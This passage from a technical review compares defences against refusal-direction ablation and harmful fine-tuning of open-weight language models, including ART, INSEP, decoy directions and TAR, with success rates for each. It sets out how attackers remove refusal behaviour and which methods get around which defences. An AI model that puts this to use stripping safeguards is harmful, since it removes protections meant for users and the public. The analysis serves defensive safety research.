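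$$\Delta L_b \approx g_b^\top \Delta\theta$$

A fine-tuning step is $\Delta\theta = -\eta g_h$, where $\eta$ is the step size, so it changes the loss on harmless answers by $-\eta\, g_b^\top g_h$. If both gradients have length 1 and SEAM has brought their cosine similarity to −0.9, each step of size 0.1 raises that loss by 0.09.

Weight orthogonalization makes the change $-\hat r \hat r^\top W$, which contains neither gradient. If this change is perpendicular to $g_b$, the formula predicts no damage. The change may also be too large for the formula to apply, because a gradient describes the loss only near the current weights. SEAM trains the model so that moving its weights in one direction damages it, but the edit can move them in another.

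TAR trains against more than one step of fine-tuning, but only along the paths that it simulates. It does not optimise for protection against the edit, which moves the weights directly to a point that those paths may never reach. TAR's lower rates still suggest that it provides some protection there.

### Training against the edit itself

Kuo and colleagues then proposed abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which applies the edit during training. At intervals, ART computes a refusal direction for every layer and finds the layer where deleting that direction makes harmful answers most likely. It edits that layer, computes the gradient on the edited model, and uses this gradient to change the original weights so that harmful answers become less likely after the edit. A separate term preserves refusals in the unedited model.

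On the Gemma model, ART lowered the edit's success rate from 93% to 49%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 0% to 11%. Kuo and colleagues also attacked safeguarded versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with both fine-tuning and the edit. They fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful.

| Safeguard | Success of fine-tuning | Success of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 76.6% | 99.0% |
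| SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| SEAM and ART | 73.6% | 78.0% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67.0% |

ART helped against the edit but not against fine-tuning. TAR helped against both, though more against fine-tuning. The edit succeeded against TAR 83% of the time here and 26% in the earlier comparison, although both used requests from BeaverTails. Kuo and colleagues used a different judge for this experiment, which may explain part of the difference, so the numbers are best compared within a single table.

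Extended-refusal training, which Abu Shairah and colleagues proposed in 2025, changes the refusals instead of simulating the attack. It spreads refusal over many token positions in the reply, so that less depends on the opening words. According to Brugere and colleagues, its developers tested it on three models of 2 to 7 billion weights, against one form of the edit, and did not compare it with other defences. These tests do not show how well it would work against an attacker who searches over layers and strengths.

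Brugere and colleagues proposed INSEP, which tries to remove the signal that the attacker measures. For each prompt, take the amount $p$ of the refusal direction in its activation vector. INSEP trains the model to lower

$$d = \frac{\big(\text{mean } p \text{ on harmful prompts} - \text{mean } p \text{ on harmless prompts}\big)^2}{\text{variance on harmful prompts} + \text{variance on harmless prompts}}$$

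If the means are 5 and 1 and both variances are 1, then $d = 16/2 = 8$. If training brings the means to 2.1 and 2.0, $d$ falls to 0.005 and the difference in means is mostly noise. Each step trains on the prompts that are still easiest to tell apart. Other terms in the loss preserve the model's refusals and its useful answers, and train it to refuse after a prefilled opening.

In a Llama model with a billion weights, the refusal direction originally ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 99.7% of the time. After INSEP, this fell to 48.8%, about the same as guessing. Another direction still separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly, but deleting it did not stop the model from refusing. This is fairly close to the boundary that Barreno and colleagues imagined, where the attacker sees everything and still can't find what to change. However, there is no proof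 that INSEP makes this search intractable.

Brugere and colleagues compared seven defences, including INSEP, under five attacks on eight models of 1 to 14 billion weights. They scored harm from 0 to 1. On Qwen2.5-7B, INSEP lowered harm from 0.801 to 0.052 under difference-in-means ablation, and from 0.847 to 0.171 under Heretic, a free tool that searches automatically for the best edit. A separately trained INSEP model scored 0.076 under Heretic, so results vary somewhat between training runs.

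INSEP also had the best average on a combined score that penalises garbled, evasive or needlessly cautious replies, at 0.799 against 0.563 for the next-best defence. Without this penalty, a model that refused everything would look very safe. Latent adversarial training (LAT), for example, brought harm down to 0.003 on the small Llama model, but the model also refused 86% of harmless requests.

The attackers in these tests measured the direction afresh on each defended model, but they did not use gradient descent to find a better one. Wollschläger and colleagues did so on undefended models, and Brugere and colleagues list the lack of such a test on defended models as a gap. Even a modest change of method helped the attacker. INSEP trains on the last token of the prompt, and when the attacker could choose among the last five positions, worst-case harm on the small Llama model reached 0.328.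 Training INSEP on all five positions reduced this to 0.133.

### Decoy directions

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, leave the refusal signal alone and add a larger false one. They take over a few little-used units in the model's MLPs. Each unit reads the amount $a$ of the refusal direction and writes along a perpendicular decoy direction $u$, in the amount

$$s\,\beta a^2 \sigma(\beta a)$$

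where $s$ and $\beta$ are constants and $\sigma$ is a function that rises from 0 to 1. With $\beta = 1$ and $s = 3.5$, a harmful prompt with $a = 3$ produces about 30 units of decoy. A harmless prompt with $a = 0$ produces none.

Let the refusal direction be $(1,0,0)$ and the decoy $(0,1,0)$. The attacker now measures a difference of $(3, 30, 0)$, which has a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with the refusal direction. If the attacker orthogonalizes the weights against this difference, a later component that used to write $(3,0,0)$ will write about $(2.97, -0.30, 0)$, so nearly all of its contribution to refusal survives.

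Muhamed and colleagues prove a more general bound. If the attacker deletes the $k$ strongest directions in the measured contrast, their overlap with the refusal directions is at most

$$\frac{\rho_R}{\sigma_k - \rho}$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the strength of the $k$-th strongest decoy, $\rho$ is the strength of everything else in the contrast, and $\rho_R$ is the part of that remainder that concerns refusal. The bound requires the decoys to be perpendicular to refusal and stronger than the remainder. In the example it gives $3/(30-3) = 0.11$. Covering more directions weakens each decoy, because a fixed total strength of 30 spread equally over nine decoys leaves 10 for each, and the bound rises to 0.43.

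On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the decoys cut the success rate of ordinary activation ablation from 85.1% to 1.8%, and that of Heretic from 88.7% to 18.0%. Each optimization run takes about two minutes on one graphics processor. An attacker can still delete the decoy, measure again and repeat. Within eight rounds, this attack succeeded on up to 65% of requests against the decoys, compared with 58% against the best trained defence. The theorem does not cover this attack, because the contrast changes after every round.

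Adding decoys is close to what Barreno and colleagues called disinformation in 2006. They observed that it reverses the roles, making the adversary a learner whose data someone has corrupted. An attacker who finds a direction by averaging activations is such a learner, and the decoys corrupt those activations. The defence also assumes that nobody has the original model, since an attacker could edit a copy the developer had already released without decoys.

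### Between prompts and edits

The decoys also weakened some attacks that work only through the prompt. The success rate of Greedy Coordinate Gradient fell from 27.7% on the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 1.7% with decoys. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that such attacks suppress the same refusal feature, as Arditi and colleagues had found earlier for adversarial suffixes. PAIR, in which a language model keeps rewording the request, still succeeded 37.5% of the time, down from 55.1%.

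This kind of transfer is unreliable. In the same tests, ReFAT, which simulates refusal ablation during training, cut the success rate of ablation to 4.4% but left that of Greedy Coordinate Gradient at 30.6%, slightly higher than on the undefended model.

Circuit Breakers disrupts the internal representations that lead to harmful answers, and its developers tested it mainly against prompt attacks. In tests by Muhamed and colleagues, it reduced ablation's success rate to 1.1% on Llama-3-8B and 6.5% on GLM-4-9B. The rate was 77.6% on Qwen3-8B and 65.0% on Gemma-2-9B, where it was 66.5% without a defence. They used a published version for Llama but trained their own for the other models, trying only a few settings, so poor tuning could explain some of the failures.

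INSEP provides a smaller hint that training a model to refuse after a hostile prefilled opening may also help against a change to the weights. When Brugere and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-7B with INSEP but without its term for prefilled openings, harm under ablation rose from 0.052 to 0.270, although results varied a good deal between training runs.

Che and colleagues asked whether a model's weakness to tampering predicts its weakness to prompts. They started with 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, produced by eight methods meant to remove knowledge of hazardous biology. They ran five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks on each version and measured how much of the knowledge came back.

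Most of the tampering attacks partly predicted how well the prompt attacks would work. Versions that were vulnerable to perturbed activations, pruning or harmless fine-tuning also tended to be vulnerable to prompts. The better of two harmful fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 versions, and at least as well as secret attacks from the UK AI Security Institute on 60. In a regression with four predictors, drawing on both tampering and prompt results, rather than prompt results alone, raised the correlation with the worst prompt attack from 0.77 to 0.83. The 65 versions are not independent, because most are successive snapshots from eight training runs.

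The evidence on refusal is weaker. Che and colleagues repeated the experiment on nine published models, eight trained to refuse and one to comply. Fine-tuning again tended to beat the prompt attacks, but with so few models they found no clear correlation between the success of the two. The success of tampering did correlate well with that of a proprietary attack that works over several turns of conversation.

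None of the six tampering attacks deleted a refusal direction. Pruning is perhaps the closest, since it changes a finished model's weights without gradient training. In the biology experiments, its pattern of successes resembled that of gradient-free prompt attacks. A change to the weights can therefore resemble a prompt attack more than fine-tuning in terms of which models it defeats.

### Separate classes or weak defences

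Most of these defences against fine-tuning do not stop it, so their failure to stop the edit does not show that the edit and fine-tuning belong in different classes.

Hossain and colleagues searched for the strongest fine-tuning attack on each of 21 models, five of them with published defences. Every model reached a harm score above 0.74. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the model defended with it had an accuracy of about 18% on MMLU-Pro, against 45% for the undefended model. In the experiment by Kuo and colleagues, SEAM cut the success of fine-tuning by only 3 points, so its failure against the edit is weak evidence of how the two attacks are related.

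Brugere and colleagues left fine-tuning out of their main comparison but reported a small test with 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning on Llama-3.2-1B. The table lists the harm scores from that test beside those for the strongest edit on each defended model.

| Defence | Mainly designed or first tested against | Harm after fine-tuning | Harm after the strongest edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.727 | 0.832 |
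| INSEP | The edit | 0.717 | 0.146 |
| ART | The edit | 0.762 | 0.049 |
| ReFAT | The edit and prompt attacks | 0.769 | 0.637 |
| Booster | Fine-tuning | 0.759 | 0.701 |
| Circuit Breakers | Prompt attacks | 0.705 | 0.286 |

Booster failed to stop the fine-tuning it was designed to resist, so its results can't support putting the edit in a separate class. INSEP and ART are much better evidence, because both clearly worked against the edit and neither gave any real protection against fine-tuning. That is a good reason for someone choosing defences to treat the two attacks separately. However, no defence in these studies shows the reverse, stopping strong fine-tuning and keeping the model useful but failing against the edit. TAR comes closest to stopping fine-tuning, and it gave some protection against both attacks.

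When a defence stops one attack but not another, that isn't enough to put the two in different classes, because the same thing happens among direct edits. In the tests by Muhamed and colleagues, ReFAT held activation ablation to a 4.4% success rate but let Heretic succeed 85.3% of the time, almost as often as on the undefended model. Decoys stopped an attacker who measured once far better than one who kept measuring. Few people would put these attacks in different classes. It seems more likely that each defence mostly stops what its designers trained or tuned it to stop.

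These results are also difficult to apply to the Berkeley taxonomy, because the fine-tuning takes place on a copy that the attacker controls and so is not causative on the stricter reading. A textbook causative attack would poison the developer's own data, and none of these studies tests a defence against that. Such a defence would be unlikely to help against the edit, which works on models trained on clean data.

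The most informative test not yet run may be one of these defences against Arbitrary-Rank Ablation, which uses gradients to fit its changes but needs no sample answers. If TAR stopped this attack and INSEP did not, that would suggest that a defence's success depends on how the attacker computes the change. The opposite result would suggest that it depends on which signal inside the model the attacker removes.

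Another useful test would apply the edit to a model with a working defence against fine-tuning. By tuning Booster's settings, Hossain and colleagues lowered harm on Qwen3-8B under a weak fine-tuning attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but none of these studies edited that version. The decoys still need to be tested against fine-tuning, which Muhamed and colleagues excluded from their threat model. Adding refusal-direction ablation to a grid like the one Che and colleagues built, with far more than nine refusal-trained models, would show whether ablation works on the same models as fine-tuning or the same models as prompts.
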